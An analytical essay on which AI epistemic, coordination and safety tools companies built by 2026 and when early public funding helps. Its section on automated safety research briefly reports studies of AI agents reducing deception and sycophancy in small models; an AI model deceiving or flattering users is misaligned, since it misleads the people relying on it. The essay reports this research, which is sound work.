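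Developers of forecasting tools can keep an unusually large share of the value they create, compared with developers of other epistemic tools, because forecasts can be traded on. Someone who finds a mistake in a price can profit by betting against it, while a correction to a news article usually sells for little. This has attracted investors. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent on a Russian-language site, reports that London-based Mantic raised $25 million in September, after its system had finished ahead of all 676 human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup. But a forecast is worth most to a trader while it is secret, which gives traders a reason not to share it with everyone else.

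### How Mantic trained a forecaster

Mantic entered its earlier tournaments with general models not trained specifically to forecast. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by Mantic for Thinking Machines, describes an attempt to do better using Thinking Machines' training service.

Mantic first had language models write about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?", covering August 2024 to December 2025. Mantic knew the answers, but they were not in the data already used to train OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120b, the model Mantic wanted to train further, because that data ended earlier. Research agents then collected background material for each question.

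Next, the model made several forecasts for each question, and Mantic rewarded the more accurate ones. Mantic measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% has an error of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% has an error of 0.49. Over many rounds, the model learned to reason in ways that reduced its error.

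Mantic tested the trained model on questions from an earlier Metaculus bot tournament, using a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research material and forecasting tools, training raised the score by only 3 points. Some training questions covered the same months as the test, so the model may have learned facts about that period as well as forecasting skill.

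This is very close to the automatic question writing that Finnveden proposed 19 months earlier. A company did it because better forecasts were its product.

### How much the specialists add

General models are catching up with specialised AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasters and would match top humans by the end of the year. If so, a user who can wait six months doesn't need a specialised forecaster, and a grant that only makes a scaffold more accurate may help only briefly.

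Results from the Metaculus contests suggest that scaffolds have nonetheless become more useful. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news and give a general model one short prompt. The best of them came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Part of that fall is probably due to an older model, because the best simple bot in 2026 used GPT-5.1 while most of the leading bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

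### The fund closes

Coefficient Giving stopped accepting proposals on February 7, 2026. On February 25 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since March 30, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one concerned with advanced AI. Neither notice gives a reason, so the closure is not evidence that the funder thought companies had made its money unnecessary or had lost faith in forecasting.

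### Did the charitable money matter?

The planned grants can hardly explain the results of 2026. Applications closed in February, and Cassi's leading ForecastBench entry dates from May. The companies had general models to build on, a way to profit from accuracy, and investors. xAI and Google DeepMind, which don't need grants, also reached parity. On this reading, the market delivered the tool that advocates had wanted, well before the funder's date of 2030.

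However, charitable funders had supported forecasting work for years before that call. Open Philanthropy had made grants to Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, and had paid FutureSearch, now one of the leading startups, to develop forecasting tests. Mantic used Metaculus questions to test its trained model, and it credits earlier published research for its system's two-stage design and for similar methods of generating questions. Metaculus offers bot makers $175,000 a year in prizes, according to its *FutureEval* (2026). The prizes attract hobbyists as well as companies, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026.

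Companies would probably have built accurate forecasters without this help, though perhaps somewhat later. The startups could have tested their systems on commercial prediction markets, where forecasters make or lose money depending on their accuracy. Those markets cover a limited range of questions, which might have slowed progress, but nobody has estimated by how much.

Charity's contribution is easier to see in what the public knows about AI forecasters. A trading firm has no reason to publish its error rate. Without ForecastBench and the Metaculus comparison, an official choosing between forecasters would have had little evidence beyond the sellers' claims and reports of their trading profits. Published comparisons are public goods. Good Judgment has called for a new contest with questions from real decision-makers, which suggests there is still room for better ones.

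### What is still missing

Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Prediction markets handle these badly, partly because they have to refund bets if the condition isn't met. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts, but buyers cannot yet tell how good they are. The AI systems that the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute, who are working on a new test, told Alexander that the systems probably still trail top superforecasters.

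Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a government's policy would cause. In Alexander's example, a party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, so its victory could predict a bad economy without causing one. An AI could separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, which would be far too much work for people. The institute is testing this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

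Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. According to Eclibra, the longest questions on ForecastBench look only one year ahead. Nobody can score FutureSearch's answer about colds until 2040, after its customers have made their decisions. Finnveden expected that forecasters would have to learn which kinds of reasoning work over periods of up to a year and then apply them to longer periods. Models trained only on old data would give a more direct test, but a company that sells an up-to-date assistant has little reason to train them.

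Governments preparing for advanced AI need forecasts of its progress, but these have been poor. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts doubt that this reflects a special problem. In the summer of 2026, the forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one that year.

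Public bodies could easily afford $8 a question. More often, their problem is that a bare probability doesn't tell them what to do. De Neufville argues that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change that, and thinks AI could provide this at a scale human teams cannot. Coefficient Giving had asked for such tools. Finnveden also wanted forecasting services for governments, but guessed that working with officials would be slow and that developers should improve the tools elsewhere first.

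Some public use of AI forecasting has begun outside government. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can see the AI systems' reasoning and check which events have since happened. The startups supplied the forecasts, but an outside group published the comparison with experts.

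## Which other important tools have companies built?

Unlike forecasting tools, tools that correct rumours or help governments keep treaties cannot pay for themselves through trading. Companies have built some of them anyway, mostly where the tool improved or protected something they already sold.

### Fact-checking and source tracing

X runs the largest live experiment in automated fact-checking, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Volunteers write and rate Community Notes, which began as a small pilot in January 2021. X has shown successful notes directly under posts since November 2022.

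To find notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, X's algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and the estimate closely matches left- or right-wing politics. In simplified form, it treats every rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Suppose left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it. The last term explains that pattern, so the note's helpfulness score stays low and X does not show it. If both groups like the note, slant cannot explain the ratings, so the helpfulness score rises. The algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, as Li and Bakker point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). A good note can therefore stay hidden if too few people have rated it.

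Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, while people still do all the rating. *World's First AI Community Note* describes how a program by an independent developer, nathanpmyoung, wrote the first AI note to be approved. The program sent a post to an AI search engine, had Claude draft a note, and then had Claude check that the cited web page supported it. The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation, which Vitalik Buterin had largely funded, paid for the work. The developer doubts that it would have happened without them.

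X's own system soon became far larger. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) built the Community Writer at SpaceXAI and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One model predicts which posts could earn an approved note. Two versions of the company's Grok model then research each post, and each version drafts up to three notes. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike or that repeat recent mistakes. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, which saves the volunteers' time.

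In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed publicly, while using only 22% of the ratings. X showed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than a year earlier. SpaceXAI has released the software for anyone to use. But DiResta found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

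Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage shrank among raters closer to either political extreme, and it shrank faster on the right. But X showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so people usually wrote first, and the typical human note collected more than twice as many ratings.

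*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of seven months of data by the think tank R Street, reports the opposite result, with X showing 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker's comparison is the better guide to quality, because R Street's covers all posts. People can write notes on anything, including posts that few raters will see, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned.

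Notes slow the spread of posts once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But notes often appear late or not at all. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have historically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If a note then cuts the rest by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the total. For 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note ever appears. Writing notes faster helps only a little, because people still have to rate them. R Street found that a typical verdict took about six hours whether a person or an AI had written the note.

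The system works worst on partisan claims, where people most need a trusted source. Notes must win enough agreement to appear, which makes them trustworthy but often keeps them off these claims. In October 2026 the watchdog NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims it had identified about the US midterm elections carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). DiResta describes a false claim that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers debunked it quickly, and both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none won enough agreement to appear.

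AI writers also depend on work they do not pay for. R Street found that they mostly cite Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and similar outlets. Many official election websites block automated visitors, so DiResta's bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same facts.

Those fact-checkers are losing money. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* survey of 141 organisations, 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Meta's payments fell from 45.5% to 34.3% of their average income in 2025, after the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta is now testing notes in Latin America as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. On Instagram, notes covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (Mantzarlis, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026). More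 than 30 fact-checking projects stopped publishing in 2025 and only 10 started, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Duke Reporters’ Lab 2026 census* (2026).

Nonprofits that build AI tools can be vulnerable to the loss of a major funder. The British charity Full Fact has AI tools that read headlines, transcribe broadcasts and scan social media for claims worth checking. Google was one of its biggest funders until October 2025, when Full Fact (2025) announced that the company had ended its support. In 2024, Google and funds it supports had given the charity more than £1 million of its £2.9 million income. That included £443,482 for the AI software, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*. New donors have since replaced some of the money.

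Source tracing has had less investment. Forethought imagines a tool that would let anyone who sees a claim look up where it came from and how well supported it is, and another that would show a speaker's track record on a topic. The Community Writer does a small part of this. When a note argues that a picture is out of context, one of its models compares screenshots of the post and the cited source to check that the images match. But readers don't learn how often the post's author has been wrong. Google has stopped showing fact-check labels in its search results, and European fact-checkers protest this change in EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026).

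Companies have built AI fact-checking, but in a distorted form. X has reason to improve its own site, under rules it sets. It has much less reason to pay for the reporting that Community Notes rely on or to correct claims on other sites.

### Negotiation and mediation

Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator that talks to each side in private and then proposes something that everyone might accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who debate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

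About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then counts these predicted rankings as votes, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members rank the leading statements themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and get a revised version.

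To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. The AI's lead was modest and the mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how it would compare with a professional.

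The discussions also moved people toward agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. An online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, had similar results overall, though opinions on Brexit did not change.

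A mediator that pleased most people by ignoring the minority would be dangerous. In the first drafts, minority opinions had a weight of 29%, the same as the minority's share of the group. After the criticism round, their weight rose to 36%.

The Habermas Machine cannot check facts or keep a discussion on topic. The researchers screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments and did not test groups larger than five, although they thought newer models could handle a thousand opinions at once. In January 2026, Tessler, Evans and colleagues still listed empirical, technical and theoretical advances that such systems need before they can fulfil their promise for democracy (*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*).

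Later researchers have questioned the aim as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that although AI speeds up mediation, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It therefore explores letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This saves time but removes the experience of deliberating, which may have changed people's minds in DeepMind's groups.

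Simpler products, such as Pol.is and Remesh, have existed for years. They let large numbers of people submit statements and vote on each other's, then use machine learning to find clusters of opinion and points of agreement. Organisations that want to know what their members or customers think will pay for this.

In high-stakes negotiations, people mostly seem to use AI to help their own side. In November 2026 the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said he had asked AI how drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine could better reflect Russia's position (24 Канал, *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди*, 2026). Any general assistant can do this, and each party has a reason to pay for one. A neutral AI mediator is harder to sell because both sides have to choose it, and each may distrust a model made by the other side's companies.

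Economic theory suggests another limit. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a deal is worth to them, in general no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade while both take part voluntarily, have reason to tell the truth and receive no outside subsidy. A more skilled mediator cannot overcome this limit, although real negotiators are less calculating than the theorem assumes and often have a reputation to protect.

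Nonprofits have begun to prepare the people who might use such tools. The Open Knowledge Foundation announced a course on AI for conflict mediators in *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026), and the AI Negotiation Forum surveyed negotiators and diplomats about their use of AI in autumn 2026. The market leaves out neutral mediation for groups that cannot easily pay for it together, such as the residents of a divided town or the two sides in a civil war.

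### Verification of agreements about AI or weapons

An AI inspector could check whether governments are complying with limits on weapons or on how fast they develop AI. The parties would agree on a list of questions and give the inspector access to secret records. It would report only the answers, then delete everything it had read. For an agreement on AI, the records might show what a data centre's chips had been doing.

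An older, simpler version of this idea is a device for inspecting nuclear warheads, which British and Norwegian specialists developed jointly in a project that began in 2007. It measured the radiation from a closed container and showed the inspector only a green or a red light, so the design of the weapon stayed secret. Governments did the work because they were the only possible users.

An AI inspector could answer many more questions than a radiation detector, but it would also have more ways to fail. If it reviewed 10,000 records a year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce ten false accusations a year between governments that already distrust each other. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more real violations through. Both governments would also have to trust the computer it ran on, not just the software.

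Companies may build some of the parts needed to verify agreements between governments. A firm considering a merger would like to examine the other firm's books without exposing them, and a hospital might want proof that an AI provider does not keep its patients' records. Products for these customers could make confidential auditing cheaper and better tested, but they would not have to withstand attacks by a hostile intelligence service. Few governments would buy a version that could, so companies have little reason to develop one. Those governments might not want the product until they had an agreement to verify, even though they might need it to reach one.

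On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. Any agreed pace would need checking, because a developer that slowed down could lose its lead to one that only pretended to.

The letter's signatories work at the companies best able to build such tools, and they turned to a government, as the theory of market gaps would predict. A company gains little from a tool that limits its own work unless it also limits its competitors, and no company can make a foreign competitor accept inspections. However, the letter is not a study of the market, and its signatories did not speak for their employers.

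Of the five kinds of tool, this one is the most likely to go unbuilt without public money. If governments start building it only when they urgently need an agreement, it may arrive too late, because agreeing on how an inspector should work takes time even if AI writes the software in a week.

### Automated AI safety research

AI companies have much stronger reasons to automate safety research. Businesses do not want to pay for a model that deceives them, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits and new laws. The companies also already have the models, computing power and researchers.

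Anthropic has shown that part of this work can be automated. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable alignment failures in small, freely available models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

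Each of these failures came with a score, so an agent could repeatedly try a method and see whether the score improved. That is a real advance for problems that people have already defined and learned to measure. But much of safety research is deciding which problems matter and whether a solution would still work on a more capable model, and an agent cannot check its answers to those questions after each attempt.

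Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE* by showing models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on average, and with 92 pairs luck often moves that figure by 5 points in either direction, so even the best model showed only weak signs of judgement.

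Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and a third scored below it. These models are much stronger than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, so progress in those subjects evidently does not automatically bring good research judgement. One weakness of the test is that it measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which proposals are promising.

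Commercial motives could widen this difference. Customers notice when a chatbot flatters or lies, and a developer can advertise a lower score on a test for those behaviors, but not a fix for a failure that will appear only in some future model. A company also has little reason to fund research that might show it should delay a product, or to share a safety method that gives it an advantage, although Anthropic did publish these results.

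Outside groups can do some of the remaining work. Experiments on small models need far less computing power than training a leading one, and any research group can rent the agents. Experienced researchers could also supply more of what *TASTE* measures by recording which ideas they rejected and why. The gap is mainly a distortion, since companies automate the research that is easy to score and useful for their current products. It could also become a delay if AI speeds up the development of more powerful models before it speeds up the harder parts of safety research.

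### Security of shared software

Companies, hospitals and governments all build on the same free software libraries, which volunteers often maintain. AI makes securing these libraries more urgent because models that help defenders find flaws can also help attackers.

In April 2026, Anthropic's new Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic held the model back from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

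Glasswing gave the selected organisations a head start of about two months in defending their systems and shared software. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. How much the public benefited from the head start depends on whether the organisations repaired shared libraries or only their own systems.

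A more lasting approach is to prove that software has no flaws of a certain kind. Testing shows that a program works on the inputs tried, while a formal proof covers every input within stated limits, and a computer can check each step. Few developers have used this method because it takes so much expert labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. They described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One proof shows that no input up to a set size can make test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips crash with a memory error, provided the programs run as a single sequence of steps.

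That result is narrower than the one for seL4, whose proof covers whether the code does everything its specification says, so counting libraries against person-years is not a fair way to compare them. Even so, Anthropic and Theorem have made practical something that Fist and colleagues had advised funders to put off until AI improved. That advice was right for this tool, and a company did the work once AI had improved.

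Anthropic had several reasons to bear the cost. The proofs advertise what Claude can do, Anthropic's own products presumably rely on free software like everyone else's, and a company that sells a model with hacking abilities has reason to limit the damage. Other software companies have similar motives, and a US government prize contest has produced more tools for finding flaws.

These motives do not lead companies to protect everyone. Anthropic chose which libraries to verify and which organisations to admit to Glasswing, and it had no duty to choose the ones that matter most to the public. Somebody also has to update a proof when the code changes. A repaired library does not protect a small water utility running ten-year-old software until someone installs it. The utility may not have the staff or money to do that, so it may get the protection late or never.

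### Would companies have built these tools by default?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's essay on AI tools prompted an argument about which tools companies will build on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. One commenter expected companies to build most epistemic and coordination tools by default, because politicians, business leaders and academics would all want better predictions and better ways to tell what is true, and negotiation tools would be valuable in corporate mergers. The commenter thought companies would have less incentive to automate research on AI safety and governance, so outsiders should concentrate on that. The commenter would have put perhaps 5% of people working on existential risk onto AI tools, rather than the essay's 30%.

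One of the essay's authors agreed that epistemic and coordination tools would eventually find a market, but replied that getting them even slightly sooner could matter, and that the most beneficial versions were not obviously the most profitable. The author added that the same argument would apply to safety research, since that research is so clearly in the interest of "whoever's winning the race".

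The commenter was right about forecasting, and largely right about fact-checking, since X built a large AI system without a grant. The prediction about negotiation has held for advice to one side but not for neutral mediation, where DeepMind produced good research but its tool is not yet routinely used in public decisions. The commenter was most clearly wrong about verification. In both mediation and verification, the product that companies can sell, private advice or a confidential business audit, differs from the one that would do the most public good, which supports the author's second point.

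The author was right that companies would not neglect safety research. Anthropic has built automated researchers, the kind of tool that the commenter feared nobody would pay for. But the commenter also argued that outsiders would be most useful in judging the quality of an AI researcher's work, which takes experience and taste, and the *TASTE* results suggest that this is still where help is most needed.

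The author's point about speed is harder to judge. A charitable grant paid for the first approved AI note on X, but X had already decided to admit AI writers, and within a year its own system was writing most of the AI notes that people saw. The grant may have made useful AI notes available some months earlier, or it may not have sped them up at all. There is even less evidence about the other tools.

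Software security doesn't fit either side's prediction neatly. It is a risk-targeted tool and a public good, yet companies have put serious effort into it. Whether a tool is epistemic, coordination or risk-targeted is a poor guide to whether companies will build it. A better guide is whether some company already sells a product that the tool would improve or protect. X has a social network, and Anthropic has models to make safe and customers to keep secure, but no company has a product that treaty verification would improve or protect.

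| Tool | Who pays | What exists in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking and source tracing | X, unpaid volunteers, donors to fact-checkers | AI writes about half of the notes shown on X; source tracing is limited | Worse form: few notes on partisan claims |
| Negotiation and mediation | Each side, for its own adviser | General assistants, opinion-mapping products, the Habermas Machine as research | Only for some: little neutral mediation |
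| Verification of agreements | A few governments | Designs, and simpler devices for nuclear weapons | Unbuilt, or too late |
| Automated AI safety research | AI companies | Agents that reduce measurable failures in small models | Worse form: weak judgement of what matters |
| Security of shared software | AI and software companies | Project Glasswing, proofs for 123 libraries | Late, and only for some software and users |

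## Is it worth starting early when AI is improving fast?

A government or charity may bring an AI tool forward by only a few months, because a company would have built it soon anyway. In most industries that would be a poor use of money. Forethought and 80,000 Hours argue that AI is an exception, since a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it is meant to counter. The argument against starting early is that better models and commercial investment may eliminate this head start almost immediately.

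### Why a small head start might matter

Forethought takes the flow of money and talent into AI as a sign that good opportunities are still going unused, so moving people and money to a neglected tool should get it built sooner. It expects to gain only weeks or months on tools that are fashionable or obviously profitable. For tools that earn less, are harder to imagine or face some other obstacle, it thinks a gain of many months or even years is possible. It doesn't expect anyone to speed up an important tool by decades.

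80,000 Hours cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 as an example of a slow response. Researchers had shown by the mid-2000s that the underlying technology worked, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example also shows that urgent demand can greatly speed up development, though the vaccines still came too late for people who caught the disease in 2020.

Such delays matter more when AI is improving quickly, because a team using the newest models can offer things that a team several months behind cannot. 80,000 Hours imagines verification tools arriving a few months earlier, in time for governments to agree on safety commitments before anyone develops dangerous AI systems.

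Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) says that one of the best arguments against working on the hard problems now is that people could wait until AI is good enough to solve them. But AI may become able to cause a problem before it can analyse it.

### What a few months are worth

If a capability doubles every d months, a lead of m months is worth a factor of

2^(m/d).

If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. A defender who takes six months to turn a new model into a working tool may by then face attackers whose models are about 2.8 times as capable as the one in the tool.

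The best-known published rate of AI improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

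METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the leading models' time horizon had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. The rate depends on the period measured, so the table shows what a lead would be worth at each of METR's three estimates.

| Period | Doubling time | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
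| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.2 times |

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

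The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in the 131-day figure would put the value of a six-month lead between about 2.4 and 2.9.

A doubling of AI's time horizon can represent quite different gains in ability, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the performance of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

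AI's performance in real work may also lag behind its performance on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If useful ability in some field doubled only once a year, a six-month lead would amount to a factor of 1.4 in ability.

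For a protective tool, the main question is usually whether a model can do a particular job at all. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of hospital network takes a skilled person 40 hours, and the best models can manage 20-hour tasks. If the length of task they can manage doubles every 131 days, they will be able to break in a little over four months from now, and a defence that is six months away will be late.

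### Changing the order

Nobody knows such dates that precisely. An invented example shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the gap between the tool's arrival and the danger's arrival follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 12 months. The gap then has about a two-in-three chance of being within a year of its expected value.

Bringing the tool forward by three months changes the order only if the tool would otherwise have come up to three months after the danger. If the tool's expected arrival is μ months after the danger's, the probability of that is

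Φ((3 − μ)/12) − Φ(−μ/12),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table gives the results for speed-ups of different lengths.

| Expected arrival of the tool | 1-month speed-up | 3-month speed-up | 6-month speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the danger | 1.9% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| At the same time | 3.3% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| 12 months after | 2.1% | 6.8% | 15.0% |
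| 24 months after | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4.4% |

A three-month speed-up is therefore about six times as likely to change whether the tool or the threat arrives first when the two are expected at about the same time as when the tool is running two years late. A 10% chance of having a defence ready before a pandemic could be very valuable, but nine out of ten projects with those odds would leave the order unchanged, even if everyone involved did excellent work.

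A funder who is very unsure of the dates gains less from picking close races. With a standard deviation of 24 months, the chance is 5% in a close race and about 3% for the tool that is two years late.

Delaying the danger by three months would change which comes first just as often as speeding up the tool by as much. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up the tool, partly because a profitable technology is hard to hold back when another investor can replace one who drops out.

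A late tool still reduces harms that continue month after month, such as online fraud, so the order of arrival is not all that matters. In the example, a three-month speed-up shortens the expected time without protection by about 1.4 months in a close race and by about 2.9 months when the tool is two years late. Speeding up a tool therefore helps more against a continuing harm when the tool is sure to be late, while for a catastrophe that would happen as soon as it became possible, it helps most when the race is close.

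AI progress may be getting faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR report on Anthropic, whose models improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR concluded that AI's contribution to research is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued. Outsiders cannot fully check this because the public version of the report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

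If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a six-month lead would be worth a factor of 8 instead of 2.8. If the uncertainty about dates also halved, to a standard deviation of six months, a three-month speed-up would change the order of a close race 19% of the time. But companies would be building tools faster too, so a funder might gain only six weeks, and the chance would be back at 10%. Faster progress strengthens the case for starting early mainly when the work goes at a human pace, such as agreeing on the rules for an arms inspector.

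### Why a lead may not last

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that it is hard to have a strong and lasting effect by speeding up a tool's development. They think a temporary boost can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time or if it compounds, with each improvement making the next one easier.

The main threat to an early project's lead is that commercial investment or better general models will soon overtake it. In forecasting, for example, companies and general models caught up quickly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that markets might take a year or two to adjust. That looks optimistic for tools close to a profitable product, given how quickly X moved into AI note-writing. Their reply is more convincing for treaty verification, which no company is racing to supply.

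80,000 Hours points out that a project overtaken by a rival may still have attracted investors or produced knowledge that speeds up the next advance. This argument is strongest when the project publishes its methods, as the researchers whose work Mantic drew on did.

A temporary lead is difficult to time. If the estimate of when a danger will arrive has a standard deviation of 12 months, a six-month lead centred on the most likely date has about a 20% chance of covering the actual date. A funder who relies on being ahead when the danger arrives therefore needs either a good forecast or a lead that lasts.

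A funder may also displace private work. Suppose a startup plans to build an AI mediator and a charity announces that it will build one for free. The startup may turn to something else. The charity would then gain little, and progress may fall back to its old path when the grant ends. It is hard to hold back a technology because other investors step in when one leaves, and they can also step back when a funder arrives.

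Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's answer is to choose tools that the market rewards poorly. This works because there is little to displace where nobody is doing the work. They also suggest demonstrating a tool's value so that companies will invest in it. That can help when investors have underestimated demand, but not when users have no money to pay for the tool. If a tool has no paying customers, its funder should expect to support it for as long as people need it.

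New technology can also make early work irrelevant. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention older machine-translation tools, which deep learning made obsolete. Software written for one model may not work with the next, or the next model may do the job without it. They advise aiming for benefits in the near future, which is easier to predict, and preferring work that does not depend on a particular model, such as good datasets.

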